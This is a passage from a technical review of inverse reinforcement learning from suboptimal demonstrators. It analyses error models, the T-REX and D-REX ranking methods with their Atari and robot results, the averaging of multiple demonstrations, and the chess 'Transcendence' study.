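| Steps the demonstrator plans ahead | Log loss of the inferred reward (lower is better) | Similarity of recovered and true reward (maximum 1) | Normalised return from the recovered reward |
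|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing evenly among four rewards gives a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about its reward. The last two columns, which come from a different inference method, show that a more accurate reward doesn't always produce better driving. Even so, a learner did better after watching either short-sighted driver than after watching the far-sighted one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a demonstrator's skill limits what a learner can achieve. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

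*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related benefit from imperfect knowledge. It studies how people weigh one kind of mistake against the other when they make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a driver hears that the road ahead may be closed. The probability of closure at which the driver turns off shows how much worse they consider a dead end than a needless detour. A driver who knows whether the road is open never has to make that trade-off. The paper proves that uncertainty can make it possible to identify the exact trade-off even when the person decides suboptimally.

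Even an imperfect model of a demonstrator's bias can help an observer infer the reward. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring the short-sightedness altogether. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers chose.

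### Writing the bias into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an error model for people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so a person prefers $100 now. When the same choice is a month away, $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but changes their mind when the day comes.

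In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent goes out to eat three times and ends up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On one of the trips to the donut shop, the agent sets off on the shortest route to the café but goes into the shop when it passes it. Under a model without temptation, the inferred preference is for donuts and the café visit is noise. Under their model, which includes temptation, the probability that the agent prefers the café is 0.59. The Boltzmann model fails in cases like this because the most frequent choice isn't the preferred one.

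A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than a coin toss, which is reasonable after three meals. To check whether such inferences were plausible, Evans and colleagues showed similar routes to 120 people, who had also seen the agent choose the café twice before. The participants rated temptation as the best explanation for the agent ending up at the donut shop. The model's inference therefore matches people's judgments about a familiar situation, but this can't show that the inference is correct, because the agent in the picture had no real preferences to compare it with.

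People may also depart from the best behaviour on purpose. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them might take a detour across the grass to show that walking on grass is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid world where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible rewards. Some participants were just trying to score points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in its winnings. A robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than one that expected ordinary behaviour, even with the participants who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

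The result is odd because the teaching model predicted those participants' behaviour better. Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who had been asked to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mix of participants, the robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which was too small a drop to explain the result. A mixed model that predicted behaviour much more accurately didn't improve the robot's inferences.

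Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting a person's behaviour but worse at inferring their goals. Their example has two possible goals, three possible behaviours and nine records. One model assigns the recorded behaviour four times the probability that the other does. Yet when the models are used to infer goals from behaviour, the more predictive one gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while the other gives them 0.148. (The published proof has the wrong exponent in the second probability, but the claim holds once it is corrected.) A designer who chooses an error model by how well it predicts demonstrations may therefore choose the wrong one, as Steinhardt and Evans warned.

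### Learning the bias from data

Writing down every human bias by hand is impractical, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planner along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

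They represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. When some rewards are known, the method has two stages:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, biases included.
2. Freeze the network and, for each new task, adjust the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did there.

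If no rewards are known, the method has to learn the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues push the planner towards optimal behaviour during training to keep the method from settling on an anti-rational planner and a reversed reward.

Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators moving around a grid of good and bad squares. Some were overconfident about where their moves would take them, some were too cautious, and others were short-sighted or easily tempted. Learning how the demonstrator planned led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network used for this planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, which hurt the results far more than learning the biases helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator did better overall, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for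 the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

Their difficulty was partly one of engineering, and better networks could reduce it. The need for an extra assumption would remain.

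## Rankings as extra information: what T-REX and D-REX did and found

People can usually say which of two attempts at a task went better, even if they could never write down a model of their own biases. In 2019 Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), an IRL method that uses such judgements. Its input is a set of demonstrations, which may all be poor, ranked from worst to best. The learned reward has to score higher-ranked attempts above lower-ranked ones, but it need not make even the best attempt optimal.

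### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX represents the reward with a neural network, $\hat R$, that gives each state a number. Suppose demonstration $\tau_j$ ranks above demonstration $\tau_i$. T-REX adds up the rewards along each one and converts the two totals into a probability that $\tau_j$ is the better:

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat R(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat R(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat R(s)}$$

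Training adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$$

over all the ranked pairs.

Suppose the three-road driver records one trip down each road and ranks the good road first and the bad road last. An all-zero reward gives every trip the same total, so each of the three comparisons gets a probability of 1/2 and the loss is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 lower it to 0.75. Even one ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward, because the higher-ranked trip must have the larger total. Doubling the rewards to 2, 0 and −2 lowers the loss to 0.27. The ranking therefore determines the order of the roads' rewards but not the gaps between them, and the learner needs only the order to pick the best road.

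A reward of 5 in every state also fails to fit the ranking if the two demonstrations are equally long. If the better one lasts longer, a constant positive reward gives it the larger total and so fits the ranking. This matters in video games, where good players tend to survive longer. T-REX mostly avoids the problem at this stage by comparing excerpts of equal length.

These excerpts, or snippets, also turn a few demonstrations into thousands of training examples. Each snippet gets the rank of the demonstration it comes from. A poor demonstration can contain a good stretch, so some labels are wrong. Suppose the driver has one week with six good trips and one bad, and another with two good trips and five bad, and ranks the first week higher. If T-REX draws one day at random from each week, the label is right in 30 of the 49 possible pairs, wrong in 2, and uninformative in the other 17, because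 the driver took the same road on both days.

Once the reward network is trained, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy that maximises the network's output. This second stage doesn't use the demonstrations, so its objective has no term that keeps the learner at the demonstrator's level.

To do better than the best demonstration, the learner needs both the ranking and features that continue to track quality outside the range of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations are two middling trips and one bad one, with the middling trips ranked higher. If each road has its own separate reward, the ranking gives no information about the good road. If the reward is instead a weight times the road-quality score, the ranking makes the weight positive, so the good road gets the highest reward and the learner earns 1, while the best demonstration earned 0. In an Atari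 game, the network has to find features that extrapolate like this in the pixels.

### How much ambiguity a ranking removes

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues published theory supporting the use of rankings. Their first proposition says that in some tasks, a reward can make the expert's policy optimal but rate two other policies as equal when one is truly far worse. Ranking the three policies forces the learned reward to separate them. The second driver, who always takes the good road, is an example. The margin rule gave that driver's middling and bad roads equal ratings, so the learner earned only −0.5 on average once the good road closed. Ranking the middling road above the bad one would have raised that average to 0.

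The second proposition measures the ambiguity. If the reward is $w^\top\phi$, then the weights that make a policy $\pi$ optimal are those in the set

$$H_\pi = \left\{ w : w^\top(\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi'}) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every policy } \pi' \right\}$$

Each inequality rules out the half of the weight space on one side of a flat boundary. Brown and colleagues define the reward ambiguity as the volume of what remains, with the length of $w$ capped at 1 to keep the volume finite. They prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal. Knowing the optimal policy gives the comparisons between that policy and each of the others. A complete ranking also gives the comparisons among the others, and these extra constraints can't enlarge the remaining set.

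In the three-road example, where each road has its own reward, knowing that the good road is best leaves one third of the possible rewards, since by symmetry each road is best in a third of them. Knowing the full order leaves one sixth. But the proposition compares knowing the optimal policy with having a ranking of every policy, including the optimal one. T-REX has only a ranking of a dozen poor attempts, which the proposition doesn't cover.

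A corollary estimates how quickly comparisons remove ambiguity. If each one is a random cut through the space of weights, it removes about half of the wrong rewards that are left, so the number of cuts needed to remove $x$% of the ambiguity is

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

Removing 99% of the volume takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ comparisons, so seven random ones are enough, leaving 1/128 of the original volume. Brown and colleagues add that nobody can obtain such comparisons in practice, because that would require drawing pairs of trajectories at random from everything that could happen in the task and comparing them by the true reward.

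Comparisons among real demonstrations also overlap. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply all the others. Even on the three roads, the three comparisons leave one sixth of the rewards, not the one eighth that the formula predicts. The corollary is best read as a reason to expect that a few comparisons can help a great deal, but a designer can't use it to work out how many to collect.

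A ranking contains little information. There are 12! ways to order 12 demonstrations, so a complete ranking provides at most $\log_2 12!$, or roughly 29 bits, of information about the true reward. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that T-REX also works with partial rankings. A demonstrator could rate each attempt on a scale, or just note whether it went better or worse than the previous one. He contrasts this with methods in which a person compares clips while the learner trains, which can require hundreds of comparisons over several hours.

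### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking demonstrations is still work, and old recordings often come without a ranking. D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, is the method that Brown and colleagues designed for this case. It makes its own ranking in four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy from the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At noise level $\varepsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts as usual.
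3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy as the best.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking, then train a policy on the learned reward.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse. So features that become more common as the noise increases are probably bad, those that become rarer are probably good, and those that stay equally common probably don't matter.

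To support the assumption, Brown and colleagues suppose that the clone picks the best action with the same probability $b$ in every state. With many actions to choose from, its average number of mistakes over $T$ steps is

$$T\left(1 - b(1-\varepsilon)\right)$$

With $b$ = 0.6 and 1,000 steps, the clone makes 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 and 1,000 when it acts entirely at random. The formula gives the number of mistakes but not how much reward each one loses, so Brown and colleagues also checked the assumption by experiment. In the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried, the clone's average score fell almost steadily as they added noise.

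The three-road driver shows what this procedure achieves. Suppose the clone takes the roads in the proportions 4:2:1, as the driver does. At noise level $\varepsilon$ its expected return is $\tfrac{3}{7}(1-\varepsilon)$, which falls steadily to 0, so the assumption holds. Now compare single trips by the noise-free clone with trips by a fully random driver, and let $p_i$ be the clone's probability of taking road $i$. Among the pairs that contain roads $i$ and $j$, the preferred trip is the one down road $i$ in a share $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of cases. The T-REX loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this share, which gives

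$$\hat R_i - \hat R_j = \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

The rewards therefore differ by ln 2 and are in the right order. Maximum-entropy IRL learns the same rewards but then matches the driver and earns 3/7. D-REX instead maximises the reward and earns 1, so the whole gain in this example comes from the second stage.

In the same example, D-REX fails with the driver who has the switched signs. This driver takes the roads in the proportions 2:4:1 and earns 1/7. Adding noise to a clone of the driver lowers its expected return steadily from 1/7 to 0, so both of D-REX's assumptions hold. Yet the formula gives the middling road the highest reward, and a learner trained on that reward earns 0, less than the driver. Like the Boltzmann model, D-REX can be misled by a demonstrator's systematic error even when the demonstrator does better than chance on average.

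### Scores with T-REX

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they trained an agent on the true score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved copies of it at intervals during training. They had twelve of these partly trained copies play one full game each as demonstrations, and ranked the demonstrations by true score. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the reward network couldn't use them.

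They compared T-REX with behavioural cloning from observation, which uses the demonstrator's states but not its actions, and with GAIL, which was also given the actions. Because poor demonstrations worsen GAIL's performance, they gave it ten demonstrations from the saved copy that had produced the best of the twelve demonstrations.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
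|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four of them. It scored zero in Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies.

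Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards extrapolated by using them to score games much better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predicted totals rose with the true ones. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstrator had managed. The predictions were less accurate for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

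They also tested T-REX on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. They measured performance by distance travelled. Given only the worst nine attempts by a HalfCheetah in training, the best of which covered 12.5 units, T-REX produced a policy that covered 46.9. It used the same crawling gait as the demonstrator, only faster. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight combinations of robot and demonstration quality. The exception was Ant with its better set of demonstrations, where the learner covered 7.3 units and the best demonstration 54.6. The researchers also added a standard penalty for using too much force to the robots' reward by hand, but the penalty alone didn't make the robots walk.

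Rankings by true score are the most favourable case, so Brown and colleagues also tested less accurate ones. In Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairwise comparisons. For the Atari games, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rank pairs of demonstrations, and took the majority of six votes on each pair. The votes agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It no longer did so in Enduro and Pong, where it had succeeded with true-score rankings.

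The order in which an agent produced its attempts can also serve as a ranking, if it was improving at the time. With the robots' attempts ranked only by date, T-REX again beat the best demonstration in seven of eight cases. Brown suggests keeping the practice rounds that people go through before they demonstrate a task, which researchers usually throw away. He explains why practice is informative with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action and corrects it after each step. Rearranging its update rule gives

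$$R(s) = \frac{Q_{t+1}(s,a) - Q_t(s,a)}{\alpha} + Q_t(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a new driver's estimate for the good road goes from 0 to 0.5 after one trip, with a learning rate of 0.5 and nothing to follow, the reward was 1. A real observer sees behaviour and not value estimates, so T-REX relies on the cruder assumption that later attempts are better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumption that a demonstrator's regret shrinks over time is a close relative.

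Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on demonstrations from human novices, using 12 games for each of five Atari titles, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human game in three titles: Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman and 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, both games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims at once.

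### Scores with D-REX

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the same Atari games except Hero. The demonstrations again came from partly trained PPO agents, but they were not ranked. For cloning, the researchers used ten demonstrations per Atari game and a single 1,000-step demonstration per robot, and they generated 100 noisy trajectories per task. The last column of the table shows the results of a check described later, in which the learner received one point for every step it survived and never saw a demonstration.

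| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
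| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all but Pong. Some of these results are noisy. In Space Invaders it led by 193 points, which is less than two standard errors given a standard deviation of 501 over 20 games. In Hopper the standard deviation of its scores was 1,574, three quarters of their average. But in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest, even D-REX's worst recorded game scored higher than the best demonstration, a gap that luck among the demonstrations can't explain.

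D-REX received no rankings from a person, and its assumption that noise makes performance worse is far simpler than a model of human bias. On these tasks, that assumption was enough to separate much of what the demonstrator was trying to do from what it did badly. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that these demonstrations are too ambiguous to learn from.

### Where the other learners ended up

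The cloning and GAIL columns test the ceiling itself. In the T-REX experiments on Atari, neither method beat the best demonstration in any game, and only one of the 16 scores, GAIL's 370 in Space Invaders, beat the average demonstration. This is consistent with a ceiling at the demonstrator's level, but most of the scores are far too low for a ceiling to explain. In Breakout, a learner at that level would score about 14, but GAIL scored 0.3. In Pong, both methods scored −21, which means they lost every point.

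Better demonstrations wouldn't necessarily have helped. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) gave adversarial IRL eight demonstrations by an expert agent trained on the true score. The algorithm, changed only as needed to handle images and discrete actions, never did better than random play in Atari games. In the racing game Enduro it scored zero, as random play does, while the expert scored over 400.

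Tucker and colleagues traced part of the problem to the discriminator, which the algorithm shares with GAIL. It overfitted, memorising the recorded games and failing to recognise new ones by the same expert, so it gave the learner almost no useful guidance. The learner also had to train on a reward that changed whenever the discriminator did. They made training more stable by giving the discriminator more of the learner's past behaviour and rescaling the reward. The improved version came close to the expert in Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. In Enduro it scored some points, as the car accelerated and stayed on the road, but it drove into other cars.

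A year later, T-REX scored 587 in Enduro after learning from games in which the best score was 84. The two experiments differ in many details, but T-REX outscored the other study's expert despite learning from poor demonstrations. T-REX fits its reward only once, by supervised learning, so it avoids the unstable training that Tucker and colleagues struggled with. Some of its lead over GAIL must come from this and not from the ranking.

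GAIL is also an odd choice to represent IRL. Brown and colleagues describe it as a state-of-the-art IRL algorithm, but *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced the method Tucker and colleagues adapted, states that GAIL "does not recover reward functions at all". Neither of the 2019 experiments included a baseline that learned a fixed reward from unranked demonstrations by standard IRL and then maximised it. That comparison would have shown how much of the performance ceiling disappears when the learner stops trying to match the demonstrations.

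The D-REX experiments show a ceiling more clearly, because the baselines there mostly worked. Cloning scored between 79% and 101% of the average demonstration in Hopper, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which is about what a good copy should score.

Two scores in that table are higher than the best demonstration's. One is cloning's 1,014 in Q\*bert, where the best demonstration scored 850. The standard deviation was 721 over 20 games, so the lead is about one standard error and may be luck. It may also be a real improvement, since Brown and colleagues note that a clone can do slightly better than a demonstrator whose mistakes are spread evenly at random.

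GAIL's 2,700 in Hopper, against a best demonstration of 1,168, is harder to dismiss. In the T-REX experiments, GAIL also travelled further than the best Hopper demonstration at all three levels of demonstration quality: 8.1 units against 3.7, 11.0 against 5.4, and 12.6 against 8.0. These results are a clear exception to the ceiling. GAIL's objective is to match the demonstrator, and a learner that did so exactly could not do better, so GAIL must have departed from the demonstrations in a way that improved its performance. This may be because its cost is the logarithm of a probability and so is never positive. Each extra step lowers the learner's total cost, and in the usual version of Hopper an episode ends when the robot falls, so the cost rewards staying upright whatever the demonstrator did. Neither paper investigates this explanation.

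A learner trained on the true reward may still not outscore its demonstrator. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations trains on the real game score and uses demonstrations as a head start, but Brown and colleagues report that it beat its best demonstration in only 14 of 41 Atari games. A later version, which replaced the score with 3,400 comparisons between clips, beat its best demonstration in three of nine games. Its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's, which made them much harder to beat. Brown and colleagues blame its results on a training term that favoured the demonstrator's actions over the alternatives. So a learner with good information about the reward can still fall short because of weak optimisation or an objective that favours copying.

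### Survival, loopholes and lucky seeds

T-REX and D-REX could have done well on Atari merely by learning to stay alive. Before training, both methods pass the learned reward through a sigmoid, which makes the reward at every step a positive number between 0 and 1, so an agent always collects more by surviving longer. Brown and colleagues tested this explanation by training a PPO agent on a reward of one point per step. That agent had no information about the demonstrator, yet it beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. D-REX scored higher than the survival agent in every game except Pong.

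Enduro and Seaquest are the most informative games. In both, a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing, and the survival agent scored 0 and 1 respectively, so D-REX's scores of 248 and 801 must reflect something it learned about the task. The check is less reassuring for the other games, and even less so for T-REX, whose demonstrations were weaker. The same survival scores would have beaten T-REX's best demonstration in five of the seven games the two papers share, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider, the survival agent's 5,584 is also well above T-REX's 3,336. When the demonstrator is this weak and the game rewards survival, a learner can beat the demonstrator without inferring much.

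In early trials of D-REX, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of an idle player to the training data for each Atari game and ranking them below everything else. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward. T-REX also builds in some knowledge of the task, though less. When it compares two snippets from an Atari game, the one from the better game never starts earlier than the other, which favours rewards that grow as the game goes on.

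The enormous Q\*bert scores are weak evidence that either method worked out what the demonstrator was trying to do. Brown and colleagues found that the T-REX agent had a repeatable trick for luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained the trick, and the learned reward predicted the true score poorly in this game. D-REX used a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. The survival agent's 17,074 points also suggest that a high score mostly requires playing for long enough. Both methods still broke the ceiling as defined, since the true reward is the game score. Without Q\*bert, T-REX beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games and D-REX did so in seven of eight tasks.

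Another weakness is that both papers report the best of three random seeds for the Atari games, and reinforcement learning results vary with the seed. If scores across seeds follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best seed also requires the true score, which the learner is not supposed to have, just as choosing from Abbeel and Ng's collection of policies requires someone who can recognise good driving. This selection could account for narrow wins such as Seaquest, but not for a gap as large as 32 to 221 in Breakout. The T-REX results for simulated robots are averages over five training runs, so they don't have this problem.

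The choice of demonstrators made the test easy. Except in the five games with novice human players, every demonstration came from an agent trained with PPO, the same algorithm that trained the learner, and stopped early. Such an agent has partly learned to maximize the true reward, and more training would have corrected many of its mistakes. People, however, have habits that practice doesn't remove. Only the five games with human players tested the methods on such habits, and their rankings came from the true score. The crowd workers ranked only games played by PPO agents. Neither paper tried human demonstrations with human rankings, which is the situation a designer without a reward function would face.

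The crowd rankings allow one clean comparison, because the demonstrations and the algorithm stayed the same while the quality of the ranking changed. In Beam Rider, the workers ranked only 63% of pairs correctly, yet T-REX scored 3,457, slightly more than with a perfect ranking, so the ranking can't have contributed much there. In Enduro, they ranked 59% correctly, not far from guessing, and T-REX's score fell from 587 with a perfect ranking to 0.03.

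## Several imperfect demonstrators: when their errors cancel or expose each other

A designer who can't reliably rank demonstrations may still have several whose mistakes differ, either from different people or from one person's repeated attempts. Suppose three drivers each know a different one of three junctions. Every junction offers a good, a middling and a bad road, worth 1, 0 and −1. Each driver takes the good road at the junction they know and picks at random at the other two, averaging 1/3 per junction. In the pooled trips, the good road accounts for 5/9 of the choices at every junction and the other two roads for 2/9 each. Without any ranking of the drivers, a learner that always takes the most popular road earns 1 per junction, three times each driver's average.

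This fails if the drivers share a mistake. If two of them always took the middling road at some junction and the third always took the good one, the learner would follow the majority and earn 0 there, less than the drivers' average of 1/3.

### Averaging the flights of one pilot

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) pooled several imperfect attempts by one expert pilot to fly a remote-controlled helicopter through the same aerobatic manoeuvres. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) explain that such flights are often "suboptimal in different ways", so together they may encode the path the pilot intended.

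Averaging removes only the errors that vary. Suppose every flight is off by the same 1 metre, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The typical error of one flight is $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.2$ metres. The average of four flights is off by about $\sqrt{1+4/4} \approx 1.4$ metres, and averaging more flights cannot reduce the typical error below 1 metre.

A plain average wouldn't work for a helicopter anyway. The pilot flies faster on some attempts than on others, so the same second of two recordings can show different parts of the manoeuvre. The averaged path might also be one that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues instead assumed a hidden intended trajectory $z$ and modelled the $j$-th recorded state of flight $k$ as

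$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

Here $\tau^k_j$ is the matching moment in the intended trajectory and $\delta^k_j$ is a slow drift in position. The intended trajectory must also follow an approximate model of the helicopter's physics. The algorithm alternates between aligning the flights in time and re-estimating the rest of the model. A separate controller then steers the helicopter along the inferred trajectory.

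The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. In the "tic-toc", a harder manoeuvre, the helicopter points its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers repeatedly failed to fly it using a hand-designed path, but succeeded on the first attempt with the inferred path. They report that the result was significantly better than the pilot's demonstrations.

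They claim in the abstract that the helicopter outperformed the pilot in all cases, but say in the introduction that it flew as well and "often even better". Their evidence is plotted flight paths and videos, with no score for the pilot. Their main numerical comparison is with an earlier computer controller, whose spread in position during rolls was about 4.6 metres, compared with about 2.3 for the new one.

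The researchers also told the algorithm that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. This advice, which the recordings didn't contain, can correct a drift that the pilot repeats on every attempt and that averaging would preserve. It plays the same role as knowing which features are good does in Syed and Schapire's work. The helicopter method infers a path rather than a reward, so it can't plan a manoeuvre that the pilot never flew.

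### A vote among weak chess players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among many different people, using imitation without inferring a reward. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of chess games, without showing them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To test whether a network could outplay the people it learned from, they removed every player above a chosen rating from the training data.

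They first proved that pure imitation can't succeed. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally in every position, and player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A perfectly trained network $\hat f$ predicts the average of these probabilities. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

$$J(\hat f \mid R^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(f_i \mid R^*) \;\le\; \max_i J(f_i \mid R^*)$$

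The network earns what the average player earns, for the same reason that a learner matching a demonstrator's occupancy measure earns what the demonstrator earns. To beat the best player, it has to choose moves with probabilities different from the ones it predicts. The usual way is to lower the sampling temperature $\tau$ below 1. Each move is then chosen with probability proportional to $\hat f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$, which favors the moves predicted to be most likely. For the drivers at the three junctions, the pooled probabilities are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. At $\tau = 1$ the learner earns 1/3, as the drivers do. At $\tau = 0.5$ the proportions become 25:4:4 and it earns 0.64, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 its earnings approach 1.

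Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the players. They prove that it beats the best player in two idealised cases. In the first, a single player usually makes the best move but sometimes picks at random. In the second, each player in a group is perfect in some positions and random in the rest, like the three drivers, and the test includes positions from at least two players' areas.

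The training data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 (the paper also gives about 1450), as did the one trained on players rated up to 1300. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1450 would score about 93% against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

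Lower temperature helped mostly by preventing blunders. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's top-ranked move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found the least variety in the data with the 1500 limit. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. The pattern fits their theory, but diversity fell as skill rose across the three datasets, so the network may have failed because stronger players are harder to beat. Separating the two explanations would take a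 test that varied either diversity or skill and held the other fixed.

They also state that this effect removes errors and provides no evidence of moves beyond a human expert's ability. A vote among demonstrators can't select a road that none of them takes. An inferred reward could still favour such a road if its features carried over to it, as when T-REX found the good road from a ranking of middling and bad trips.

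### Estimating each demonstrator's bias and precision

A vote counts every demonstrator equally, including those who are consistently wrong. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to estimate from the recordings how much to trust each one. Their method, IRLEED, adds two unknowns per demonstrator to the Boltzmann-rational model. The first is a personal bias $b_i$. Demonstrator $i$ acts according to a perceived reward with weights $w + b_i$, where $w$ holds the true weights. The second is a constant $\beta_i$, the demonstrator's precision, which measures how consistently they choose what they perceive as best.

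The algorithm looks for the values that make all the recordings as probable as possible. The gradient for the shared weights is

$$\nabla_w = \sum_i \beta_i\left(\bar f_i - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[f_\tau]\right)$$

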